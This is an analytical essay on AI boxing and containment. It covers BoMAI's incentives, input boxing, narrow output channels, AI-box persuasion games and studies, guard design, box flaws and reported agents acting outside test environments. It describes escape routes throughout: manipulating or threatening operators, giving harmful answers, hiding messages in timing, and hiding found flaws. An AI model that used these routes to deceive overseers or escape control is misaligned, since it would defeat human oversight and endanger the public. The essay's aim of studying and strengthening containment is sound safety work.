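This answers the objection, but the commenter is partly right, because the walls don't have to be as strong as those around an ambitious AI. To gain anything, BoMAI would have to send something out of the box, have it take effect, and get the result back before the episode ended. If episodes last an hour, BoMAI can't benefit from a leak that takes a year to exploit, though an ambitious AI could use it to escape. The builders can rely on this difference only if they are sure the AI is short-sighted, and nobody knows how to verify that for a large neural network.

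### What the operator takes home

Wei Dai, who won several of Cohen's prizes, pointed out that the easiest way for BoMAI to get a perfect score may be to manipulate the operator. The operator might then leave the room and spread harmful but very persuasive ideas, even though the AI never aimed at that. Cohen thought such a catastrophe unlikely, because surprising results usually come from something optimising for them, and BoMAI optimises only for what happens in the room. That is a good reason to expect less danger from BoMAI than from an AI that is trying to escape, but it is less reassuring if many operators spend many hours in the room.

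Dai also showed that BoMAI's incentives can make its answers harmful. Suppose an operator lists some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the AI gets more reward by saying no, because the operator would otherwise leave and end the rewards.

Cohen and colleagues also raise the worry that BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving. This works if the operator knows which actions to avoid, but an operator who has unknowingly agreed to something harmful wouldn't know.

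Even if it makes no threats, BoMAI gives the answers that seem best to the operator, and these may not be true. To find mistakes, Cohen and colleagues suggest asking in a later episode for the best argument against an earlier proposal. Dai objected that the AI would also choose this argument to be persuasive, so the operators would need another episode to argue against it, and so on. If every argument has ten possible replies, there are 100,000 chains of five replies to examine.

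Cohen expected the operators to get better at spotting bad reasoning, until good reasoning became the AI's easiest way to convince them. This seems plausible in subjects where an experiment can show who was right, but in philosophy or politics the operators might become more confident without becoming better judges.

### Limiting what the AI knows

These proposals limit what an AI can send out or what it can gain. *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, which Elliot Mckernon wrote from ideas by Justin Shovelain, proposes limiting what the AI can learn, which the article calls input boxing.

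It relies on a result by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd about controlling a system, such as keeping a room at a steady temperature. Each bit of information that a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's disorder by at most one bit more than it could have without looking. Shovelain's idea is to add up the AI's information:

information available = what it started with + what it has gathered − what it has used

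If the easiest escape requires more information than this, the AI can't escape, whatever its intelligence.

If, for example, a combination lock has 1,024 equally likely codes, an AI that knows nothing about the code has one chance in 1,024 of opening it on the first try, however clever it is. Each bit of information it learns about the code doubles that chance, so it needs ten bits to be certain of opening the lock.

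The AI safety researcher John Wentworth had considered a similar rule, that *N* more bits of observation allow at most *N* more bits of optimisation, and found a counterexample. A short password can unlock a very long message, so learning a few bits can allow an AI far more optimisation than the rule permits. The article replies that the password is valuable only because the AI can then read the message, and that input boxing would limit that reading too. The reply is correct, but it means the builders have to control everything the AI might ever read, including anything already stored in the box.

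The lock is secure only if the AI gets one guess, since with 1,024 guesses it can open the lock without any information. The equation also treats information as something the AI uses up. This makes sense for a gas, whose molecules keep moving, but an AI that has learned a fact about its guard's character can reuse it. Above all, nobody knows how much information the easiest escape requires. A plan that would work on almost any guard requires very little information about the one on duty.

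Language models are the worst case for input boxing because they already know so much about people and computers. An AI trained only on mathematics would be a better candidate. The article also suggests withholding only the dangerous information, or making the AI wait 24 hours for news. Both would be more practical, but the article says that withholding only some information gives up the guarantee.

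### Work that fits through a narrow channel

The value of an oracle depends on how much useful work it can do when it has few answers to choose from. These examples assume that the box releases answers at fixed times:

| Task | What leaves the box | The AI's freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Factor a large number | Two primes, smaller first | 1 bit |
| Find out whether a conjecture has a proof | "Accepted" or "rejected" from a proof checker | 1 bit |
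| Pick one of a million compounds to test | Its place on the list | 20 bits |
| Design a protein 100 amino acids long | The sequence | Up to 432 bits |
| Advise a government | A page of text | Up to 16,000 bits |

Machine-checked mathematics best suits an AI whose answers are tightly restricted. People write the statement, the AI writes the proof, and a proof checker reports one bit, which shows whether the proof is valid. No person has to see the proof. Mathematicians would learn that the theorem is true but not why, which is a loss because they often value the ideas in a proof more than the result. Still, knowing that a proof exists would help them decide where to spend their time, and engineers could rely on the theorem without understanding it.

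If the builders want to read the proof, the AI has much more freedom, because a theorem usually has many proofs. A simple program could delete comments, rename the variables and put the steps in a standard order, but the AI would still choose the argument, and a mathematician might study that argument for months.

Software is riskier than a theorem because it has to run outside the box. If a proof covers only the software's output, the AI could still hide a message in the software's timing.

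Cohen suggested a task in biology that needs no human judge. BoMAI would propose a protein, and an automatic laboratory would make it, measure one property and set the reward. He added that this example makes the strength of the box more important. Since the laboratory measures only one property, a protein that scores well could also do something nobody thought to test. The builders could reduce this risk by having the AI choose from a list of proteins that biologists already consider safe, though it would then be much less likely to find anything new.

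Advice about strategy, politics or the AI's own safety doesn't fit through a narrow channel, because it is long and no program can check it. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes running several different superintelligences in separate boxes, where they would verify one another's work and modify themselves until they were aligned, while humans stayed completely outside the system. This might find errors that people would miss. However, AIs trained in similar ways may share faults, and every message between the boxes is another chance for them to cooperate against the builders, as in the example of the two five-bit answers.

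In the discussion of BoMAI, Christiano argued that people whose AI gives them only answers that look good to a human would quickly fall behind rivals with less restricted AI advisers. He was thinking of someone trying to navigate a complicated world, for whom a narrow channel is clearly a handicap. It is much less of a handicap for a laboratory that wants to know which of a million compounds to test, because 20 bits are enough to identify one of them.

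## Whether the people guarding the box can be persuaded

If a boxed AI gives advice in ordinary language, somebody has to read it. In writing on AI boxing, a gatekeeper is a person who talks to the AI and could let it out. Many people feel sure they could keep the AI in, because they can always say no, however clever its arguments are. Yudkowsky tested that confidence by playing the AI himself.

### The AI-box experiment

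In the AI-box experiment, two people talk by text for at least two hours. One plays the AI and the other plays a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays a small sum. Yudkowsky published these rules in 2002:

- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can refuse for any reason or none, and can drop out of character.
- The AI player can argue without any ethical restraint, but can't offer or threaten anything in real life.
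- The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets it out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count.
- The AI player decides how any test in the imaginary world turns out.
- Neither player reveals what they said, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and against David McFadzean for $20 that July. Both let him out, McFadzean after about four hours, according to *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002).

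People then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play. He won the first of three such games, lost the other two, and stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. The higher stakes may explain the losses, but the players were different too. The first two players, in the earlier games, had been convinced that not even a superhuman AI could persuade them, while the later ones seemed mostly curious. The later player who gave in had tried to ignore the money, and thinks Yudkowsky couldn't have beaten anyone with a real reason to hold out.

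In the mailing-list discussion, Yudkowsky said he kept the transcripts secret so that readers couldn't tell themselves they would have resisted. One reader's reaction to a later game suggests he was only partly right. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) includes the log of a game that the AI player won. The reader said they would never have done what the gatekeeper did if they were worried about the AI's intentions, but still found the log very convincing evidence that a boxed AI could talk people into releasing it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out why a gatekeeper gave in.

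### Later games

Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* reports that many, but not all, of them released him.

A player called Tuxedage reports two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. Two more people then agreed to pay $300 each to play as gatekeeper, or $750 if they lost, and both kept the AI in the box.

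According to Tuxedage's *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, the two gatekeepers had put the AI's chances at 2% and less than 1%, while Tuxedage had put them at 90% and 85%. If Tuxedage's estimates had been right, the chance of losing both games would have been only 1.5%. Despite winning, the gatekeepers came to think Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% or 90% of the time.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game between Datawitch, a software engineer, and a housemate, Ra, who played the AI. Datawitch had at first dismissed the idea of playing because losing seemed impossible, but let the AI out after about four hours. In another game, lessdazed played the AI for forum points and failed to get out.

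| AI player | Games | Released | Kept in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Corwin | 26 | "many" | some |
| Tuxedage | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| lessdazed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI player in pinkgothic's log | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ra | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### How much the games prove

Excluding Corwin's games, the AI won six out of twelve. This is not a reliable estimate of how often a gatekeeper would give in, because the players were volunteers, many of them already interested in AI risk, and people are more likely to write about a surprising defeat than an easy win. One reader of Datawitch's post had won as a gatekeeper without reporting it, and wondered how many others had done the same. Yudkowsky calls his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

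In the games, some people who were sure they would refuse gave in, even to a human. A gatekeeper's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they can resist.

The games can't show whether a real guard would be easier or harder to persuade than the gatekeepers were, because there are differences in both directions. The gatekeepers knew that no AI would get out, so they had much less reason to resist than a real guard would. Some might have given in to make people take AI risk more seriously. In 2002, the cryptographer Hal Finney asked in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* how committed the gatekeepers had been, and he later suggested that other people question them in public before a game. On the other hand, Datawitch points out that a real AI could be far more intelligent than any human player and could talk to a guard for eight hours a day.

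The rules also remove delay as a safeguard. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. SoundLogic released Tuxedage but, after "a fair bit of thought", no longer agreed with that decision. Real builders could require a week's delay between deciding to release the AI and releasing it.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

Controlled experiments are much better evidence of how far talking to an AI changes people's minds, although the AIs in them are not superintelligent. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest such studies, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, with a combined sample of 76,977. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. Both mattered more than making the models larger.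 The changes that made models more persuasive also made their statements less accurate.

Models can already persuade better than many people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that models did better than human persuaders who were paid for succeeding. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI also persuades better than experts.

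But a persuasive AI doesn't always succeed. The comparison with paid persuaders also found that people followed the AI's advice less over repeated conversations, once they had seen that it was unreliable. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it, but that later corrections reversed the effect. This would help a guard only if someone noticed that the AI had misled them.

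Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared hidden persuasion with open persuasion. They built a chatbot and randomly divided 3,160 American voters into three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
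- Another used the ordinary chatbot.
- The last used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to take someone in the middle of the range past about 1% of other people. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to pass about 14%. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would shift the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by one.

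Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because people rarely have such conversations by choice. This is less reassuring about a box, because a gatekeeper has to talk to the AI and reads whatever it writes. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned, so the open conversation is a better comparison for the gatekeeper's situation.

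### From an opinion to a broken rule

A guard who comes to sympathise with the AI may still refuse to release it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on the difference between opinions and actions, with 14,779 British adults. After talking to an AI for about seven minutes, people could sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

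The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign, so a guard's opinions after a conversation may be a poor guide to what the guard will do. The effect on signing was also mostly among people who already supported the cause, which is a reason for builders not to choose guards who already think the AI deserves its freedom.

Signing a petition involves almost no effort or risk and breaks no rule, whereas a guard who releases an AI could lose their job and, if the builders' fears are right, endanger everyone. None of these experiments tested whether people would do anything like that, so they don't show that current AI could persuade a trained guard to open a box.

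A small risk can still be too large if the guards face it every day. If each day's conversation has a one in 10,000 chance of ending in a release, the chance of a release is 3.6% over a year and 31% over ten years. To be 95% confident that the daily risk is below one in 10,000, the builders would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a release. Those trials would also need a persuader as capable as the boxed AI, which the builders don't have.

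### The argument that no guard is safe

Yudkowsky said his experiment was meant to refute people who plan to keep an AI boxed until it convinces them that it is friendly. The general argument behind it is as follows:

1. For every guard, there is some series of messages that would lead that guard to release the AI.
2. A sufficiently capable AI can work out what those messages are.
3. The guard keeps reading long enough to receive them.
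4. That guard's decision is enough to release the AI.

The first premise is plausible for most people, but nobody has shown that it holds for everyone. For example, a guard who can't read the AI's language would be very hard to persuade by text. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* suggests that AI safety researchers make bad guards because they are unusually willing to change their minds in response to an argument. It recommends people with simple, firm moral beliefs, or people trained not to give way, such as prison guards or spies. This is good advice for choosing guards, but a guard who ignores every argument can't judge whether the AI's advice is any good, so somebody else has to read it.

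The second premise is the most uncertain. An AI can't rehearse on the actual guard, and one suspicious message might get it switched off. But a language model starts with a lot of information about people, and each of the guard's replies gives it more. Researchers found that special training increased persuasiveness more than model size did, which suggests that a more capable AI isn't automatically a much more persuasive one. Still, nobody has tested an AI far more intelligent than the people it is talking to.

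The rules of the game guarantee the third premise, but a real guard can walk away. Yudkowsky has since imagined a harder version in which the gatekeeper can end the game at any time by destroying the AI and has promised friends to do so immediately. He thinks he would have a decent chance of winning even then, at least against someone who believes in boxing. This is only a prediction, and a guard who did destroy the AI immediately would read at most one sentence from it.

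The fourth premise is the one that builders can do most about, because they decide how much power each guard has.

### Limiting what a guard can do

Prisons show how an organisation can make its guards harder to persuade. In Byzantine Laser's discussion *The AI Box Experiment*, Arenamontanus observed that many prisoners must argue for their release, but very few get out that way. Prisons punish disloyal guards and check important decisions, so a prisoner has to overcome the system as well as a guard. A critic of the comparison replied elsewhere that most prisoners have little to offer a guard, while a superintelligence might have a great deal. Builders can copy the checks, but an AI might still succeed more often than prisoners do.

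Another contributor noted that psychologists talk to prisoners without having keys to the cells. Similarly, the people who talk to the AI could have no means of releasing it. Arenamontanus objected that "freeing" the AI might only require someone to run a program on a computer with internet access, or to build something on its advice. Yudkowsky's rules don't count this as a win for the AI, so in this respect the games understate the danger. Preventing this kind of escape requires restrictions on what leaves the room, even if the guards have no keys.

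**Several people who must all agree.** If an AI has an independent 10% chance of persuading each of five guards, and release requires all five, it has a one in 100,000 chance of getting out. But guards, like arbiters, probably wouldn't fail independently, because an argument that works on one may work on the others, and a guard who has given in can argue on the AI's behalf. Builders could reduce this problem by appointing some decision-makers who never read the AI's messages or hear a colleague's account of them. Those decision-makers would have to rely on other evidence, such as test results.

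Adding people also increases the risk wherever one person can do harm alone. If any of the five could smuggle out a message, the AI would have a 41% chance of finding a willing helper. Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers in 2002, but said he didn't have time to run such games himself.

No argument can persuade a proof checker, so builders can remove the human reader whenever a simple program can judge the answer. But no such program can judge most advice, and if a language model read the advice instead, the boxed AI could try to manipulate that model too. Even a simple checker might have a bug that the AI can exploit, and people still have to decide what to do with the answers it accepts.

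If the guards follow a rule never to release the AI, they don't have to judge whether it is friendly, so its arguments for release are irrelevant. The contributor who mentioned psychologists compared such a rule to a life sentence without parole, under which no appeal for sympathy can get the prisoner out.

The rule works only if people keep it. Some gatekeepers in the games had also resolved never to give in, but gave in anyway. The builders' superiors could change the rule, especially in an emergency that the AI seemed able to solve. If the AI were safe, keeping it boxed forever would waste much of what it could do.

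A delay gives people time to reconsider an exception, but it may not be enough. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot's effect on people's opinions of social media faded by only 40% after three weeks. The rule is easiest to keep for a short test, because the builders can erase the AI at the end. For a longer stay, they could build the box without any way to release the AI. A guard who changed sides would then need engineers, tools and time to release it.

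## How the builders' own mistakes limit the box

Even a box with no way to release the AI can have a flaw that its builders never noticed. Builders can guard only against attacks that they or their helpers can think of, and they may be wrong about how their own machine works. They must also leave no flaws at all, because the AI needs only one to escape. On this argument, a sufficiently capable AI will eventually get out of any box that less capable people build.

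The conclusion follows only if there is a flaw to find. Yudkowsky, who argues against relying on boxes, accepts this in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If a system has no way of misbehaving, it doesn't matter how much cleverer the attacker is than the designer. The question is then how close builders can get to such a system, and whether they could tell if they had succeeded.

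### Flaws that chance never finds

The dialogue uses the example of a program that accepts one kilobyte of input to show how a flaw can stay hidden. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input has a one in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of triggering the flaw, so the program could take a billion random inputs a second until the end of the universe without failing. But an attacker who understands the program chooses inputs deliberately and might find a bad one quickly.

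Years of trouble-free use are therefore weak evidence that a box will hold, because ordinary programs don't search for its flaws. The builders have to do that themselves, and it takes an unusual way of thinking. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier recalls opening an ant farm, a toy that came with a card for ordering live ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address he wrote on the card.

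### Distrusting one's own assumptions

Yudkowsky calls the habit of imagining attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia". He considers it easier than the other half of security, which is guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions.

In his example, a programmer with ordinary paranoia encrypts a file of passwords and hides the key. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so their safety depends on the assumption that no attacker can make it do so. A better designer stores only a one-way hash of each password, the result of a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. The computer checks a password by repeating the calculation, and an attacker who steals the file still doesn't have the passwords.

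If builders think of ten signals that the AI might send through a cooling fan, they can write software to detect all ten, but the AI might use an eleventh. Removing the fan blocks every signal the AI could send through it, including those the builders haven't thought of. For the same reason, a list of permitted actions is better than a list of forbidden ones, which would leave out any action the builders hadn't imagined.

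MIRI's dialogue also recommends taking harmless surprises seriously. The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical flaw, even if nobody can see how to steal data with it. A crash proves they were wrong about how their code works. By this standard, builders should stop a test if the AI's computer draws slightly more power than they predicted, and find out why before restarting.

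Builders have less to get wrong when a box depends on fewer assumptions. If it depends on 100 independent assumptions, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 37%. With 20 such assumptions, the chance is 82%.

Yudkowsky also draws a conclusion that counts against boxing. He argues that builders should make an AI that never looks for ways to hurt them, and should never run one that does in the hope that their defenses will make its search fail. This is good advice if builders can follow it, but they mostly need a box when they can't tell whether their AI is looking for ways to hurt them.

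### Unknown physics

The most extreme flaw that builders could fail to imagine is one that depends on an undiscovered law of nature. The Alignment Forum lists unknown physics among the more speculative escape routes, and Babcock and colleagues mention the idea that an AI might choose computations that trigger unknown physical effects in its processor.

A boxed AI can use only the energies available in a computer chip, which runs on about one volt. Physicists have collided particles at more than ten trillion times the energy an electron gains from one volt, and have found nothing that would make a chip behave differently. A new force could exist at low energies if it were too weak for laboratory instruments to detect, but then the AI would struggle to affect anything with it.

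A more worrying possibility is that an AI could run patterns of activity that nobody has tried, though any surprises would probably come from known physics. The Rowhammer flaw in memory chips, for example, surprised engineers but involved no new physical law.

Suppose the builders think there is a 1% chance that unknown physics breaks their box and a 50% chance that an ordinary mistake does. The chance that neither happens is 0.99 × 0.5 = 49.5%. Ruling out unknown physics would raise this only to 50%, while halving the risk of ordinary mistakes would raise it to about 74%. These figures are invented, and *On Controllability of AI* points out that a worst-case plan may leave out things nobody knew to include. But builders should give unknown physics little weight until they have nearly eliminated ordinary mistakes.

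Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had critical flaws within the previous two years.

### The software flaws of 2026

AI has since become much better at finding such flaws. On one benchmark, models went from finding under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In six months of scanning some of the world's most important software, the company's models found more than 29,000 possible flaws.

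The public record shows the same trend. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another count found 97,664, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is also changing which types of flaw people discover, which suggests that earlier searches tended to miss some types.

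Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings by early November but marked only 217 as fixed. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives later figures of 629 confirmed fixes for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or about 12%.

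The backlog is probably smaller than the largest figures. By October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the 29,000 possible flaws, and the developers of curl, a file-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Cornelißen (2026) also points out in *Glasswing* that the public list leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix.

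Even so, the figures are strong evidence that careful people overlook flaws in programs they have used and inspected for years. They are weaker evidence about a small box with a proof of correctness, because most of those programs had no such proof.

Ordinary companies can tolerate a backlog of unfixed flaws. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to prioritize flaws by whether attackers are using them, which systems are exposed and how much damage an attack would do. Builders of a box can't rely on these priorities, because the AI inside could use a flaw that no human attacker has exploited.

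### Why a test environment is not a strict box

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) both report that AI agents acted outside their test environments.

Those environments were very different from a box built for isolation. Companies design them to run realistic tasks thousands of times, so convenience matters a great deal. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. In its three incidents, a configuration mistake left the internet available. An agent that uses access left open by mistake reveals very little about whether it could break out of a properly closed box.

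The incidents do show that builders can miss their own mistakes for months. The earliest of Anthropic's cases dated from April, but the company found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. People who build a strict box could also connect the wrong cable, and a proof about the design wouldn't reveal the error, so they would have to inspect the finished machine and keep inspecting it.

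### How long a flawed box lasts

Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of finding a way out in each year of its own thinking time. The chance that it is still inside after *t* of these years is 0.99^*t*, which is about 0.004% after 1,000 years. An AI that thinks a million times faster than its builders would get through those 1,000 years in less than nine hours.

This calculation assumes that the box has a flaw. If there is a probability *p* that it has none, the AI can search that flawless box forever without getting out. The formula becomes:

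chance that the AI is still inside = *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.99^*t*

| Chance of no flaw, *p* | After 10 subjective years | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 91.4% | 42.9% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 95.2% | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 99.0% | 93.7% | 90.0% |

The chance that the box holds never falls below *p*, the chance that the builders made it without flaws. A more capable AI might have a 10% chance each year of finding a way out of a flawed box, and would then almost certainly escape within a century. But its ability wouldn't change *p*, which depends only on what the builders made.

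The disagreement over whether a superintelligence would always escape is therefore largely about *p*. *p* is practically zero for an ordinary operating system, while engineers could reasonably defend a figure above 99% for a receiver that accepts a single byte. Nobody knows how to measure *p* for a whole box, including its power supply, walls and staff.

Builders can learn about *p* by waiting only if the AI would leave as soon as it could. In that case, if they start with a 50% chance that the box has no flaw and the AI is still inside after 100 subjective years, the formula raises that chance to 0.5 ÷ 0.683, or 73%. But an AI that had found a way out might wait for a better moment, such as the day its builders connect the box to something valuable.

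The steady 1% is also a simplification. The AI would tend to find the easiest flaws first, which would lower the risk in later years, but it would also learn more about the box, which would raise that risk.

### Layers that share a mistake

If builders can't make one layer perfect, they can add more, but layers, like arbiters and guards, may not fail independently. If a box had three layers that each had a 10% chance of failing, and they failed independently, the chance that all three fail would be 0.1%.

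Now suppose that half of each layer's risk comes from the same source, a 5% chance that the builders misunderstand something all three layers depend on, such as how the processor keeps programs apart. The chance that all three fail is then at least 5%, fifty times higher than before. Adding seven more layers that depend on the same processor would not bring it below 5%.

In MIRI's dialogue, a designer hides seven encryption keys in seven places on a disk. An attacker who finds the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk, so the other five add almost no protection. The extra code for hiding them may contain the bug that lets the attacker in. Yudkowsky therefore wants one main defense that builders expect to be unbreakable, with others behind it only if they don't make the system harder to understand.

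Babcock and colleagues put more trust in layers, and recommend combining several dissimilar mechanisms with alarms so that a bug in one doesn't open the whole box. The two recommendations are compatible if the layers depend on different assumptions. A proof about a kernel and a one-kilometre gap between computers are unlikely to fail for the same reason, but two sandboxes on one processor might well, even if different companies wrote them.

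### Finding the flaws first

A box has a finite number of flaws, and the builders can remove them one by one. New flaws keep appearing in the world's software partly because developers keep writing new code, but builders can freeze a box's design once it is finished. The record of seL4's verified code since its proof is encouraging, though the builders also have to be right about their hardware.

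Before running a powerful AI, builders can also have weaker ones search its box for flaws. Anthropic already has its models look for weaknesses in its sandboxes. It also asks outside testers to have each model try to escape its own sandbox before the real tests start, under close supervision and without internet access. This is sensible, but a model that aimed to escape later would have a reason to hide the best flaw it found, so builders should have other models search the box too.

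Suppose a box has 20 flaws, and a weaker AI has an 85% chance of finding each one, as on the benchmark. On average, it would miss three. Three such AIs working independently would all miss the same flaw in just 0.07 cases per box on average, but this again assumes that they don't tend to miss the same flaws. The flaws one AI misses are likely to be the difficult ones, so the others will probably miss them too. The benchmark can't measure how many flaws only a superintelligence would find, because it consists of flaws that people already know about.

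Slow fixing is less of a problem for a box, because its builders control all the code and don't have to wait for volunteers to repair it. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, compared with 629 confirmed fixes in other people's projects, though the issues may not be comparable.

### A box that only has to last for a test

A flawed box may still hold during a short test. At the same 1% rate, an AI that thinks at human speed would have only a 0.06% chance of finding a way out of a flawed box during three weeks of tests. If it thought a thousand times faster, it would have more than 57 subjective years to search, and the chance would be 44%. At a million times human speed, it would almost certainly succeed.

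A short test is therefore safe only if the AI can't do much thinking during it, so builders should limit the AI's thinking time as well as the number of days, for instance by slowing the AI down. They should also add up the thinking time across all their tests. If each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed had given an AI one hour to think, the total would be 16 years, and the chance that an AI found a way out in at least one run would be about 15%.

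### Why a sound design might go unused

Even builders who know how to make a secure box may decide not to. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky estimates that a careful project in new territory takes at least 50% or two years longer than a careless one, whichever is less. He calls this a very optimistic minimum. The careful project also has to attempt less. He says OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular operating system, can do, because OpenBSD's developers couldn't check that much code. Developers also can't add security at the end, because every part an attacker can reach has to be robust from the start.

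A careful project may therefore lose to a careless rival. Yudkowsky argues that better tools won't change this, because people can always use a tool that makes careful work fast to do careless work even faster. He is probably right that the careless project will finish first, but its lead could shrink. If AI can write a proof in a few weeks that used to take twenty person-years, a careful company gives up much less by waiting for it.

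The people in charge also have to want to keep the AI in a box. In the dialogue, for example, the head of a drone company worries that competitors will reach the market first, but not that someone might trick the drones into giving away money. Yudkowsky thinks hiring a security adviser wouldn't help, because the adviser would have to win an argument over every precaution.

Companies sometimes give up a lot for security. In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. But it says this effort didn't cover its test environments, especially those run by outside companies. A strict box would require giving up far more, particularly if the AI had to run under encryption or at a thousandth of its normal speed.

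A company would pay the whole cost of its box, while most of the harm from an escape would fall on other people. Its box also wouldn't protect anyone from a rival's AI. If ten companies each independently had a 90% chance of using a strict box, the chance that all ten did would be about 35%.

Anthropic says the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", under which companies would slow down together. If such an agreement also required strict boxes, no company would fall behind the others by using one. But inspectors would also need to look for copies outside the boxes, because a company could keep one copy of its AI in a perfect box and run another somewhere else.
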